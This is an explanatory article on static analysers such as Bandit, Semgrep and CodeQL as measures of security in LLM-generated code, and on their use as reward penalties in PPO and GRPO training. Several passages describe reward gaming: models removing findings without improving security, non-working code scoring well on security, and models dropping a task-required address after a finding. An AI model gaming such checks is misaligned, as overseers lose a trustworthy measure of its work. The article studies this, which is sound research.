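`$FUNC` stands for any function name, three dots for any arguments, and three dots in quotation marks for any fixed string. Semgrep reports a call that matches the first pattern unless it also matches the second. The rule therefore reports the directory listing that goes through a shell, but not a fixed command such as `"ls -l"`, which Bandit reports at low severity. With a similar exclusion, a rule for `eval` would report `eval(expression)` but not `eval("2 + 3")`.

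The rule can also automatically change `shell=True` to `shell=False`. In the directory listing, this removes the vulnerability but breaks the program. The command is still a single string, so Python on Linux looks for a program whose entire name is `ls -l reports` and doesn't find one.

Semgrep needs only the source code and a set of rules. But these two patterns each match a single call, so they cannot show whether a variable in that call holds untrusted input or a value the programmer chose.

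### Following the data

Taint analysis addresses this by tracing whether untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation without being made safe on the way. Marquer, Bianculli and Briand (2026), in *SAGA*, use the standard terms. Untrusted data enters the program at a source, and a sink is an operation that is dangerous if such data reaches it. Sanitisation is whatever makes the data safe in between. In this web version of the directory listing, the source is the request and the sink is the shell call:

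```python
def show_listing(request):
    name = request.args["folder"]
    command = "ls -l " + name
    return subprocess.check_output(command, shell=True, text=True)
```

A taint analyser marks `name` as tainted because it comes from the request. It then marks `command`, which contains `name`, and reports a finding on the last line, where tainted text reaches a shell. If the programmer had written `shlex.quote(name)` on the third line, an analyser that recognises this function as a sanitiser would not mark `command` and would report no finding.

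The table compares the methods on four ways of listing a directory. The taint analyser is assumed to check for shell injection and to have rules for the relevant source, sink and sanitiser.

| Command | Bandit | Semgrep's shell rule | Taint analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, through a shell | Two low findings | None | None |
| Folder name from a web request, through a shell | High finding | Finding | Finding |
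| The same, with `shlex.quote` | High finding | Finding | None |
| Folder name from a web request, in an argument list | Two low findings | None | None |

Only taint analysis separates the second and third rows, because the difference lies in what happened to the text before the call.

The original function, `list_directory(name)`, contains no source, so a taint analyser will report it only if it treats function arguments as untrusted. Code models often write a single function with no program around it, so this setting can determine the result. Analysers can also miss vulnerabilities in whole projects if their lists of sources and sinks are incomplete. Marquer and colleagues ran Pysa, a taint analyser for Python, with its standard lists, and it missed nearly all the known vulnerabilities in their test, probably because the lists did not cover those projects.

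Designers of these tools must also decide what counts as influence. Suppose a program sets `folder = "reports"` when the user types 1. The user affects the value but cannot insert their own text. Marquer and colleagues call this an indirect flow and count it as tampering. Under this strict definition, a tool would raise a false alarm if the program then used `folder` in a shell command.

CodeQL uses data flow more generally. According to Siddiq and colleagues, it converts the source code into a database of functions, variables, the order in which statements can run, and the movement of data between them. It then searches the database with queries written in a language called QL. One query might find every path from a web request to eval, even if the program reads the request in one function and calls eval in another. Bandit flags the calculator wherever it appears, whereas CodeQL can distinguish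 a project that passes strangers' text to the calculator from one that passes only the programmer's own formulas. To do so, CodeQL needs the code that calls the calculator as well as the calculator itself.

### What the deeper analysis costs

Marquer and colleagues timed several analysers on a laptop, using 108 known vulnerabilities from 82 Python packages. They then repeated the test on 38 of these, with rules written specifically for those 38. Their own tool, SAGA, follows data through the program.

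| Tool | 108 vulnerabilities, standard rules | 38 vulnerabilities, special rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 79 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Semgrep | 2,634 seconds | 212 seconds |
| Joern | 2,306 seconds | 966 seconds |
| Pysa | 15,722 seconds | 772 seconds |
| SAGA | 31 seconds | 12 seconds |

Bandit is fast because it ignores execution order and data flow. The test did not include CodeQL. Joern, the tested tool closest to it in design, also converts a program into a structure that users can query, and building and analysing that structure takes time. Pysa's time of 4.4 hours in the first test is misleading because, by default, it also analysed all the Python packages installed alongside the project. The researchers turned this off for the second test.

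SAGA's times show that a tool can follow data quickly, but they exclude the manual work. One of the researchers chose a suitable definition for each vulnerability and marked the relevant sources and sinks by hand. For the other four tools, a developer spent three months learning how they worked and writing the special rules. Researchers cannot prepare every program this way when they need to scan many thousands, each generated for a different task.

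### Safeguards that are missing

Eval and shell calls suit static analysers because the dangerous code is there to find. Many other flaws consist of something the programmer left out. The following function deletes an invoice for a user who has logged in:

```python
def delete_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    database.delete(invoice_id)
```

The function never checks whether the invoice belongs to the user, so any customer can delete another customer's invoices. Its syntax tree contains one ordinary function call, and the same call would be fine in a tool that only administrators can use. A rule against `database.delete` would flag both programs, and would still flag this function after the programmer added the check.

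Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, give the example of a program that stores a password as a plain SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length code computed from the password. The program works, but it lacks a salt, the random value that gives two users with the same password different hashes. The safe directory listing also lacks a safeguard, a check on which folders the user may see, and neither of its two low-severity findings is about that.

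An analyser can find a missing check if someone specifies where the check belongs. A CodeQL user could, for instance, search for functions that delete an invoice without first checking who owns it, but that rule requires knowledge of the application that a general rule set lacks. Tracing tainted data covered only 51 of the 108 vulnerabilities in Marquer and colleagues' test. Most of the others needed different definitions, since a flaw can also come from calling functions in the wrong order or failing to verify an input.

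Code can also include a safeguard that is too weak. In one of Rahman and colleagues' examples, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B wrote a calculator that checked the user's text against a blocklist, a list of forbidden content, before passing it to eval. The program passed its unit tests but failed the security test. Bandit's rule matches this call to eval, but it would also match if the check were sound. Most of the flaws in the study were missing checks, however, and static analysers reported the relevant type of weakness in only 15% of the programs that worked but were insecure.

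## How well findings match real security flaws

A static analyser can report a finding in a program that nobody could attack, or report nothing about a program with a real flaw. If findings lower a model's training score, both mistakes affect what the model learns.

### Precision and recall

Suppose an analyser scans 100 working programs, 40 of them vulnerable, with these results:

| | Finding | No finding | Total |
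|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Safe | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Precision is the share of programs with findings that really are vulnerable, here 30 of 60, or 50%. Recall is the share of vulnerable programs that have findings, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe programs that have findings, here 30 of 60, or 50%. A program that calls `eval("2 + 3")` would be among the 30 safe programs with a finding. The function that lets any customer delete another customer's invoices would be among the 10 vulnerable programs without one.

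These numbers mean little without the share of all programs that are vulnerable. An analyser that flagged every program would have 100% recall and 40% precision, because 40% of the programs are vulnerable, but its findings would carry no information. A finding is informative only if precision exceeds the share of vulnerable programs, which happens when the analyser flags vulnerable programs more often than safe ones. In the example, a finding raises the probability of a flaw from 40% to 50%.

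### Independent verdicts on three sets of tasks

Measuring an analyser's precision and recall requires comparing its findings with a verdict on each program from another source. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, November 2026) makes this comparison for three open models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (14 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-72B (72 billion) are from the same family, while DeepSeek-V4.1-flash is newer and much larger.

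The models wrote Python programs for three sets of tasks. SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks, with separate unit tests for function and security. BaxBench has 84 web application tasks, and the researchers ran the resulting programs in isolated containers and attacked them with real exploits. The third set was a 73-task version of RiskyPy, which is designed so that its tasks tend to produce findings. For this set, GPT-5.1 judged whether each program worked and whether an attacker could exploit it.

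A program counted as flagged if Semgrep reported an error or warning, or if Bandit reported a finding of at least medium severity and confidence. The low-severity findings that Bandit gives even to safe argument lists therefore did not count. The results below cover working programs only:

| Tasks and model | Programs | Vulnerable | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% | 5.6% |
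| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-72B | 280 | 81.1% | 80.0% | 5.3% |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 347 | 62.0% | 75.0% | 4.2% |
| BaxBench, Qwen2.5-72B | 67 | 61.2% | 68.0% | 41.5% |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 166 | 41.0% | 38.6% | 32.4% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53 | 56.6% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-72B | 181 | 58.0% | 61.2% | 81.0% |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 211 | 45.5% | 47.6% | 93.8% |

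(Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote only 12 working BaxBench applications, too few to interpret. The other two models attempted every task three times, so their counts are larger.)

On SecEvalPlus, the analysers missed about 95% of the vulnerable programs, so fixing every program they flagged would still have left nearly all the vulnerable ones unchanged. Many of the flaws in that set have no code pattern that a rule could match.

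On RiskyPy, the analysers flagged 80% to 94% of the vulnerable programs, but they also flagged most of the safe ones. The published rates imply false-alarm rates of 70% and 71% for the two Qwen models and 86% for DeepSeek. As a result, flagged programs were only two to three percentage points more likely to be vulnerable than programs overall. On BaxBench, DeepSeek's flagged applications were slightly less likely to be exploitable than its applications overall.

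### Showing findings to a model as it writes

False alarms would do less harm if a model could recognise them. Lunghi and colleagues tested this by showing models the findings during generation, without any training. In their main method, Steering, Semgrep scans the unfinished program each time the model completes a line, as long as the code so far is valid Python. If Semgrep reports a finding, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds the finding to the prompt with a recommendation that GPT-5.2 wrote in advance for that rule. The prompt includes an instruction to put the task first if it conflicts with the recommendation. The model then continues from where the code was cut. If the same finding returns in the next round, the model starts writing the program over. Each program can go through at most five corrections.

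A second method, Comment, inserts the analyser's message into the code as a comment. The researchers also ran two versions of FDSP, one with Bandit and one with Semgrep. In FDSP, an earlier method, the model receives an analyser's report on its finished program and tries several repairs. The control was Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own program without an analyser.

The table shows the effect of Steering on RiskyPy. The middle column gives the joint rate (the paper's "combined rate"), with GPT-5.1 judging both function and security. In the last column, GPT-5.1 still judges function, but code counts as secure if neither analyser reports a finding.

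| Model | Functional and secure | Functional, no findings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 31.5% → 28.8% | 17.8% → 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.7% → 30.6% | 19.2% → 44.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 52.5% → 64.4% | 10.0% → 57.1% |

Steering greatly improved all three models as measured by the analysers, but only DeepSeek improved in GPT-5.1's ratings. Neither Qwen model improved significantly in those ratings with any method tested. The share of DeepSeek's programs that GPT-5.1 rated secure rose from 54.3% to 77.6%, but the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%.

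Part of DeepSeek's gain may not need an analyser, since Self-Refine raised its joint rate to 63.5% without one. Using an analyser did take far fewer tokens. Self-Refine generated 18.3 times as many tokens as a single unguided attempt, compared with 1.7 times for Steering. FDSP with Bandit reached the highest joint rate, 66.2%, and generated 9.8 times as many tokens as a single attempt.

Steering, Comment and the two versions of FDSP pass findings to the model, which gives 12 comparisons across the three models. The share of working programs with no findings rose significantly in all 12, by 12 to 48 percentage points. By GPT-5.1's verdicts, only two showed a significant gain, both for DeepSeek. The joint rate fell in seven of the other ten, so a general improvement is unlikely to have been missed because of small samples alone. With Comment, for example, DeepSeek's share of working programs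 without findings rose from 10.0% to 22.4%, while its joint rate fell from 52.5% to 45.7%.

The starting figures help to explain the gap between the two measures. Without guidance, 52.5% of DeepSeek's programs were functional and secure, but only 10.0% were functional and free of findings. Most of its functional, secure programs therefore had false alarms. Rewriting such a program to remove the finding improves the analysers' measure but not security. The same happens when a rewrite removes the finding but the program still has that flaw or another one.

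### Results for eval and shell calls

Lunghi and colleagues also recorded what happened each time a particular rule interrupted a model during Steering. The table combines all three sets of tasks. "Fixed" means a working but insecure program became secure and still worked. "Unchanged" covers cases where the rule still matched at the end and cases where the unguided program was already secure.

| Rule and model | Cases | Fixed | Broken | Finding gone, still insecure | Already broken | Unchanged |
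|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eval, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 33 | 21 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| eval, Qwen2.5-72B | 63 | 2 | 23 | 1 | 5 | 32 |
| eval, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 19 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Shell call, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 45 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 33 |
| Shell call, Qwen2.5-72B | 48 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 38 |
| Shell call, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 18 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

DeepSeek fixed 21 of its 33 `eval` cases, the best result for any rule that came up at least ten times. The Qwen models fixed two of 82 and broke 29, and a fivefold increase in model size made little difference. As with the calculator, removing `eval` means writing new code to replace it.

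All three models broke more programs than they fixed when responding to findings about shell calls. This is surprising because replacing a command string with an argument list is usually simple, though Lunghi and colleagues point out that the surrounding code often has to change as well. The many unchanged cases are hard to interpret because they include both ignored findings and programs that needed no repair. The separate rule for exec interrupted each model at most three times and led to no fixes.

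Repairs worked better when one component could replace another. For example, Python's standard XML parser has a safer substitute with the same functions. Under a rule against the standard parser, DeepSeek fixed 30 of 99 cases and broke two. Qwen2.5-72B fixed nine and broke six.

The verdict applies to the entire program, so a successful repair of `eval` doesn't count as fixed if the program has another flaw. The "broken" column also leaves out initially secure programs that Steering stopped from working, because they count as unchanged.

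### When a finding contradicts the task

BaxBench's specification requires code that a Semgrep rule flags. Its applications run in containers and must listen on the network address 0.0.0.0, which accepts connections from outside the container. The rule flags this address because it can expose a server more widely than the programmer intended, but in BaxBench the exposure is deliberate.

The rule interrupted the models in 83 cases where the unguided application had worked. In 79 of them, the model removed the required address despite a prompt to put the task first. Usually, the new address accepted connections only from inside the container, so nobody outside it could use the application.

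An application that doesn't work can't be attacked, so fewer successful exploits don't necessarily mean better security. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that the exploits broke into fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share that both worked and withstood the exploits fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. Under FDSP with Bandit, only 2.4% of DeepSeek's applications worked, and none from either Qwen model did.

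Models do not follow every finding. Many RiskyPy tasks call for requests to web addresses that the program receives at runtime, which another Semgrep rule flags. DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53.4% of those cases. Human developers tend to ignore false alarms, which at least leaves their code intact. Because the instruction to put the task first had so little effect on BaxBench, Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing findings that conflict with the task before giving the rest to the model.

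### How far experts agree on what is secure

All the RiskyPy security results depend on GPT-5.1's judgement, so Lunghi and colleagues compared its judgements with those of two software engineers, who had eight and seven years of experience. Each engineer labelled the same 50 programs as secure or insecure, and they agreed on only 33. One labelled 30 programs secure and the other 17.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula *κ* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected if each person had assigned labels at random in the same proportions they actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here *a* is 0.66 and *c* is 0.60 × 0.34 + 0.40 × 0.66 = 0.468, so kappa is 0.36, which researchers usually call "fair" agreement.

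GPT-5.1 agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%, more often than the engineers agreed with each other. It matched them on 28 of the 33 programs they labelled the same way. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for one more human reviewer, but the engineers did not share a standard. The same engineer was stricter in 15 of their 17 disagreements. Using that engineer's labels would count more programs as insecure and probably raise the analysers' precision on RiskyPy.

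The SecEvalPlus and BaxBench results come from tests and exploits, so they do not depend on such opinions. These methods can miss flaws that their designers did not think of, but a successful exploit is strong evidence that a flaw is real.

### Flaws confirmed by people or by proof

The analysers did somewhat better in a larger human check. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, February 2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human verdicts on 1,080 programs. GPT-4o had written ten programs for each of 108 tasks, criticising and improving its own code as it went. One trained reviewer examined every program. A second examined one program per task, and the two agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.94.

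This agreement is much higher than that between the two engineers in the RiskyPy study, probably because the reviewers looked only for the one type of weakness each task targeted. The labels therefore can't be used to check findings about other weaknesses, which may have been correct.

The reviewers found 39% of the programs vulnerable. The analysers compared with them as follows:

| Analyser | Precision | Recall |
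|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 52% | 54% |
| CodeQL | 67% | 34% |
| Both report a flaw | 76% | 30% |

All three precision figures are well above 39%, so a finding was real evidence of a flaw. CodeQL's findings were more reliable than Semgrep's, but CodeQL missed two thirds of the vulnerable programs. Requiring both analysers to report a flaw reduced false alarms further but meant missing even more vulnerable programs.

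Semgrep rated 60% of the programs secure, close to the reviewers' 61%, but it classified individual programs correctly only 65% of the time. The totals nearly matched because it flagged roughly 200 safe programs and missed roughly 200 vulnerable ones.

For some types of flaw, analysers find almost nothing. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, April 2026) studied flaws for which a mathematical solver could calculate a triggering input. Most involved integer overflow in C. In a typical case, a program reserves memory for *n* four-byte integers by calculating 4*n*. If the computer stores the result in 32 bits, it keeps only the remainder after division by 2³². For *n* = 2³⁰ + 1, the result is 4 instead of about 4.3 billion, so the program reserves four bytes and then writes far beyond them.

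A solver confirmed flaws in 90 of 250 generated programs. Six established tools, including Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, together flagged only two of the 90, and CodeQL flagged none. Those two detections were partly luck, because Semgrep had flagged a different function in the same code.

Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the competing tool they used to identify the flaws. Their proofs are also narrower than they may sound. The solver shows that a calculation can overflow in 32-bit arithmetic if *n* can take any value, but not that an outsider can choose *n*. On most modern computers, C would do this particular multiplication in 64 bits. The researchers attacked seven selected examples from the wider study, and six of the attacks succeeded. Their findings also have little bearing on `eval`, which a rule can detect without any arithmetic.

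### The case for analysers

Analysers do much better when the researcher knows which flaw to look for. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used CodeQL with queries matched to the weakness in each task. Twelve of the 41 queries came from earlier research and targeted particular test scenarios. The researchers inspected 40 generated programs by hand, half of which CodeQL had flagged, and found that it had classified 37 correctly, with a precision of 95.0% and a recall of 90.5%.

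The recall figure is probably too high for the full set of programs. CodeQL missed a flaw in two of the 20 unflagged programs in the sample (10%), and unflagged programs made up much more than half of the full set. If CodeQL leaves 70% of programs unflagged, as was typical for the unmodified models, the same error rates imply a recall of about 80%, still far above the 34% that Firouzi and Ghafari measured. The targeted queries are a likely reason for the difference, although the two studies also used different models and tasks. Sun and colleagues describe CodeQL's results as a proxy for security that makes large comparisons possible and repeatable.

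Simple pattern matching can also catch a flaw that deeper analysis misses. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), a critique of research on secure code generation, gives the example of a function that loads a login token with pickle, Python's format for storing objects. Like `eval`, pickle can run code supplied by an outsider. CodeQL lost track of the untrusted data partway through the function and reported nothing. Bandit flagged the program because its rule checks only for the call to pickle.

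The `eval` results from Steering also suggest that findings for this construct are more accurate than most. In at least 27 of DeepSeek's 33 cases (82%), the unguided program had been insecure. These include the 21 programs that DeepSeek fixed and the six that stayed insecure after the finding disappeared. By comparison, the precision for all of DeepSeek's RiskyPy findings was 47.6%. The comparison is rough because some of these 27 programs may have been insecure for reasons unrelated to `eval`.

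The other main argument for Bandit is speed. Reviewing 1,080 programs by hand takes a lot of work, whereas Bandit can scan that many short programs quickly and will give the same answer every time. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (Shao, Cardei and colleagues, May 2026) compared analysers in a setting where speed matters a great deal. A diffusion language model starts with a sequence of blanks and fills them in over many passes, instead of writing from left to right. The researchers scanned the unfinished program several times during generation, blanked out the code around each finding and let the model fill it in again.

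They tried this on 150 tasks with separate tests for function and security, using Dream-Coder 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Analyser | Secure | Functional and secure | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 14.7% | – |
| Bandit | 62.7% | 17.3% | 36% |
| Semgrep | 62.7% | 17.3% | 288% |
| CodeQL | 54.7% | 14.7% | Timed out |
| The researchers' own | 80.7% | 24.7% | 6.1% |

Bandit and Semgrep each added four programs that were both functional and secure, while the researchers' own analyser added 15. Their analyser uses detection rules from Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, so new rules do not explain the difference. Its advantage is that it can analyse incomplete programs, which ordinary analysers are not built to do. The comparison is therefore a weak test of how accurate the standard tools are on finished code, and CodeQL's result shows only that it was too slow. All the percentages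 come from tests, not the analysers, so the small gains with Bandit and Semgrep are at least independent evidence that their findings can help.

### What the error rates mean for a score

Suppose a program loses one point if an analyser flags it and nothing otherwise. A vulnerable program then loses *R* points on average, where *R* is the recall, and a safe program loses *f*, the false-alarm rate. The average reward for being safe is the difference, *R* − *f*. The studies above give very different values for it:

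| Analyser and programs | Recall | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit or Semgrep, DeepSeek on SecEvalPlus | 4% | 2% | 2 points |
| Bandit or Semgrep, DeepSeek on BaxBench | 32% | 36% | −3 points |
| Bandit or Semgrep, DeepSeek on RiskyPy | 94% | 86% | 8 points |
| Semgrep, Firouzi and Ghafari | 54% | 32% | 22 points |
| CodeQL, Firouzi and Ghafari | 34% | 11% | 23 points |
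| CodeQL with targeted queries, Sun and colleagues | 90% | 5% | 85 points |

(The differences are in percentage points. The false-alarm rates follow from the published precision, recall and share of vulnerable programs. The last row uses the 40 inspected programs, so its recall is probably too high.)

With the targeted CodeQL queries, such a score would mostly reward secure code. On RiskyPy it would barely favour a safe program over a vulnerable one, and on BaxBench it would slightly favour the vulnerable one. These are averages over all rules, so a score that counted only `eval` findings could have a larger difference than the RiskyPy row shows.

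Averaging over many programs reduces random errors, but it does not solve the problem because an analyser makes the same mistake every time on the same code. A model that often writes a safe but flagged construct would lose points each time, and could regain them by switching to code that is no safer. A flaw that no rule detects would never lower the model's score. Semgrep's errors in Firouzi and Ghafari's study cancelled out in the total, but they would not cancel out in a score, because each program receives its own reward or penalty.

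A scanner may also find nothing wrong with a program that does not work, and precision and recall miss this error when they are calculated only on working programs. When Qwen2.5-Coder-14B repaired its RiskyPy programs with FDSP and Semgrep, the share that Semgrep flagged fell from 74.0% to 1.4%. A score based only on findings would have been almost perfect, even though 52.0% of all the programs had no findings and did not work.

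## How findings become a training penalty

A score based only on an analyser's findings rewards any program with nothing to flag, even if it doesn't work. Developers who train a model with an analyser therefore usually combine its findings with unit test results. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) uses one of the simplest combinations, in which 60% of a program's score comes from running it and 40% from scanning it with Bandit. Sijwali and Saha tested this reward only on a very small scale, but it illustrates how such penalties work and when they have no effect.

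### One round of training

In each round, the model writes one or more programs for a task. Software runs the unit tests on each program, an analyser scans it, and a formula combines the functional and security rewards into one score. The update makes programs that scored better than expected more likely, and those that scored worse less likely. A finding affects the model only through this score, whereas with Steering the model received the text of each finding.

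A program's advantage is its score minus the expected score. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which a second network, called the value function, learns to predict the expected score. To keep each change to the policy small, PPO divides the new probability of each choice by the old one and gives no further incentive for change once this ratio leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, PPO with that range averaged 0.82, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Without any limit, the average was −0.39, because training went very badly on one task.

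This limit slows the growth of rare choices. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on large-scale reinforcement learning from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.01. The incentive to raise that probability stops at 0.012, while a token already at 0.9 can rise to 1. So if a model almost always starts its calculators with `eval`, a safer start can become common only over many updates.

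Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve maths problems. PPO's value function is typically about as large as the policy, which makes training expensive. GRPO does without it. The policy writes a group of programs for the same task, and the group's average score serves as the expected score. The advantage of program *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / *s*

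where *r*ᵢ is its score and *s* is the standard deviation of the scores in the group. Here is the calculation for four made-up scores, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.365:

| Program | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.10 |
| B | 0.7 | +0.2 | +0.55 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.55 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.10 |

The update makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely. A program's score matters only relative to the others in its group. If the other three programs had all scored 0.9, B's 0.7 would have been the lowest score, and the update would have made B less likely. In this basic form of GRPO, every token in a program also gets the same advantage, so a finding on one line lowers the advantage of the harmless lines too.

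### SecureCodeRL's score

SecureCodeRL calculates the score of each program as

R = 0.6 × R_func + 0.4 × R_sec

where R_func is the functional reward and R_sec the security reward. The tasks come from APPS+, a collection of competitive-programming problems in which a program reads its input as text and must print exactly the right output. Sijwali and Saha first tried three open models with about 7 billion parameters on these tasks. The best passed all the tests on 14.3% of tasks and the worst on 1.3%. If only a full pass earned a reward, almost every program would score zero and the policy would have little to learn from.

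Many of the failures were near misses. About 60% involved wrong output, and in another 25% the program printed nothing, often because it calculated a value but had no print statement. R_func therefore gives partial credit:

| What the program achieves | R_func |
|---|---|
| Syntax error | 0.0 |
| Valid Python | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints something | 0.6 |
| Passes *k* of *T* tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × *k*/*T* |

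R_sec is 1.0 if Bandit reports nothing and falls towards 0 if it reports findings. Sijwali and Saha do not specify how much each finding lowers R_sec. For illustration, the next table uses an assumed R_sec of 0.5 for code with a finding for `eval`. The code's task is to read an arithmetic expression and print its value.

| Program | R_func | R_sec | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks the tree and prints the value | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
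| `print(eval(input()))` | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Walks the tree but prints nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| `eval(input())` | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.44 |

This is a sensible order, with the secure working program first and the insecure broken one last. SecureCodeRL uses PPO, but under GRPO the penalty would make `eval` less common only if the policy already wrote enough secure working programs. If GRPO compared these four programs, the average score would be 0.72 and the working `eval` program would have an advantage of +0.34, so the update would make it more likely despite the penalty. In a group with three secure working programs and one working `eval` program, the average would be 0.95 and the `eval` program's advantage would be −1.5, so the update would make it less likely.

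A larger penalty can make a working program score lower than a secure one that doesn't work. If a finding for `eval` lowered R_sec to 0, the working `eval` program would score 0.60, less than the secure program that prints nothing. A secure program that prints a wrong answer would score 0.76. With these weights, a working `eval` program beats every secure program that fails all its tests only if its R_sec is above 0.4. This happens because R_func gives partial credit to programs that fail all their tests. If R_func were simply the share of tests passed, those secure programs would score only 0.40, and the working `eval` program would always score at least 0.60.

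Even a program with a syntax error seems to score 0.40, because Bandit cannot report any findings in it. Sijwali and Saha counted all their test programs as clean, although more than half were not valid Python. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also combines a detector's result with the share of tests passed, but gives −1 to any program that does not run. When Lunghi and colleagues ran FDSP, they discarded candidate repairs that did not parse.

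The penalty can also fall on harmless code. Sijwali and Saha illustrate insecure shortcuts with this example:

```python
formula = "a + b"
out = eval(formula)
```

This is no more dangerous than `eval("2 + 3")`, but a program containing it would lose as many points as one that calls `eval` on untrusted input.

### From severity to a number

*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025) gives an exact formula for turning findings into a score. Each finding has a weight based on its severity: 0.5 for information only, 1 for low, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. The score is 1 / (1 + *W*), where *W* is the sum of the weights.

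Applied to the Bandit findings for four of the earlier example programs, the formula gives these scores:

| Program | Findings | *W* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator using eval | One medium | 2.5 | 0.29 |
| Calculator that walks the tree | None | 0 | 1.00 |
| Directory listing through a shell | One high | 5 | 0.17 |
| Directory listing with an argument list | Two low | 2 | 0.33 |

The safe directory listing now beats the dangerous one, but it still loses two thirds of the available score over two low-severity reminders.

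The first finding lowers a program's score far more than later ones do. Removing a program's only medium finding raises its score by 0.71, while removing one of ten raises it by 0.004. A model that writes code with many findings therefore gains little from small improvements.

This score makes up 50% of the full reward, the unit tests 30% and correct formatting of the answer 20%. If Bandit's findings were the only ones, a calculator with no findings that failed every test would score 0.70, more than the 0.64 for the working `eval` calculator. But Robeyns and Aitchison also penalise many faults unrelated to security, such as missing documentation and slow loops.

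They trained three small models with GRPO, each with and without the quality score, and tested them on separate problems:

| Model | Quality score | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

The quality score rose for all three models, but the smallest passed fewer tests. Human judges who did not know which model wrote each program preferred the Qwen model trained for quality in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. This is good evidence that training with analysers can get a small model to write code that people prefer. However, the results combine all kinds of faults, so they don't show whether the training reduced the use of `eval` or shell calls. In the main example, the improved program has no unused import and includes type hints.

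### When one reward is easier to earn

Reward weights such as 0.6 and 0.4 do not reliably set a model's priorities. In experiments at NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (*GDPO*, 2026) found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, a model often maximises the easier one regardless of the weights. A penalty for security findings can create this imbalance, because avoiding a finding can be much easier than solving the task.

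Adding rewards together also hides where the points came from. Suppose a program can earn one point for working and one for being secure, and GRPO compares two programs. If one earns both points and the other earns none, their advantages are +0.71 and −0.71. If the first program works but uses `eval`, so that it earns only one point, the advantages are the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

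GDPO, the method Liu and colleagues propose, calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds them. In this example, the program that earns both points gets +1.41 and the program that works but uses `eval` gets +0.71. A later step rescales the advantages across all tasks but keeps this difference. GDPO did better than GRPO in experiments on tool use, mathematics and programming, but none of the rewards measured security.

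Liu and colleagues also tested a rule from earlier work that gives the easier reward only if the harder one reaches a threshold. In their maths experiments, they aimed to stop a model from earning points for short but wrong answers. The rule improved performance on the more important goal more than a larger weight did. SecureCodeRL has no such condition, so a broken program can receive the full 0.4 for security.

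### The SecureCodeRL experiment

Sijwali and Saha trained DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-Instruct, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They started with supervised fine-tuning on APPS+ solutions and then trained several variants with PPO. The most successful variant, PPO-continue, resumed training from an earlier one, PPO-simple. Each model then wrote programs for 20 tasks that were not in its training data.

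In the table, the last column gives the lowest average score that is possible under the partial-credit rules, given the other results.

| Model | Valid syntax | At least one test passed | No Bandit findings | Reported average R | Lowest possible R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 45% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| PPO-simple | 15% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| PPO-fresh | 25% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.43 |
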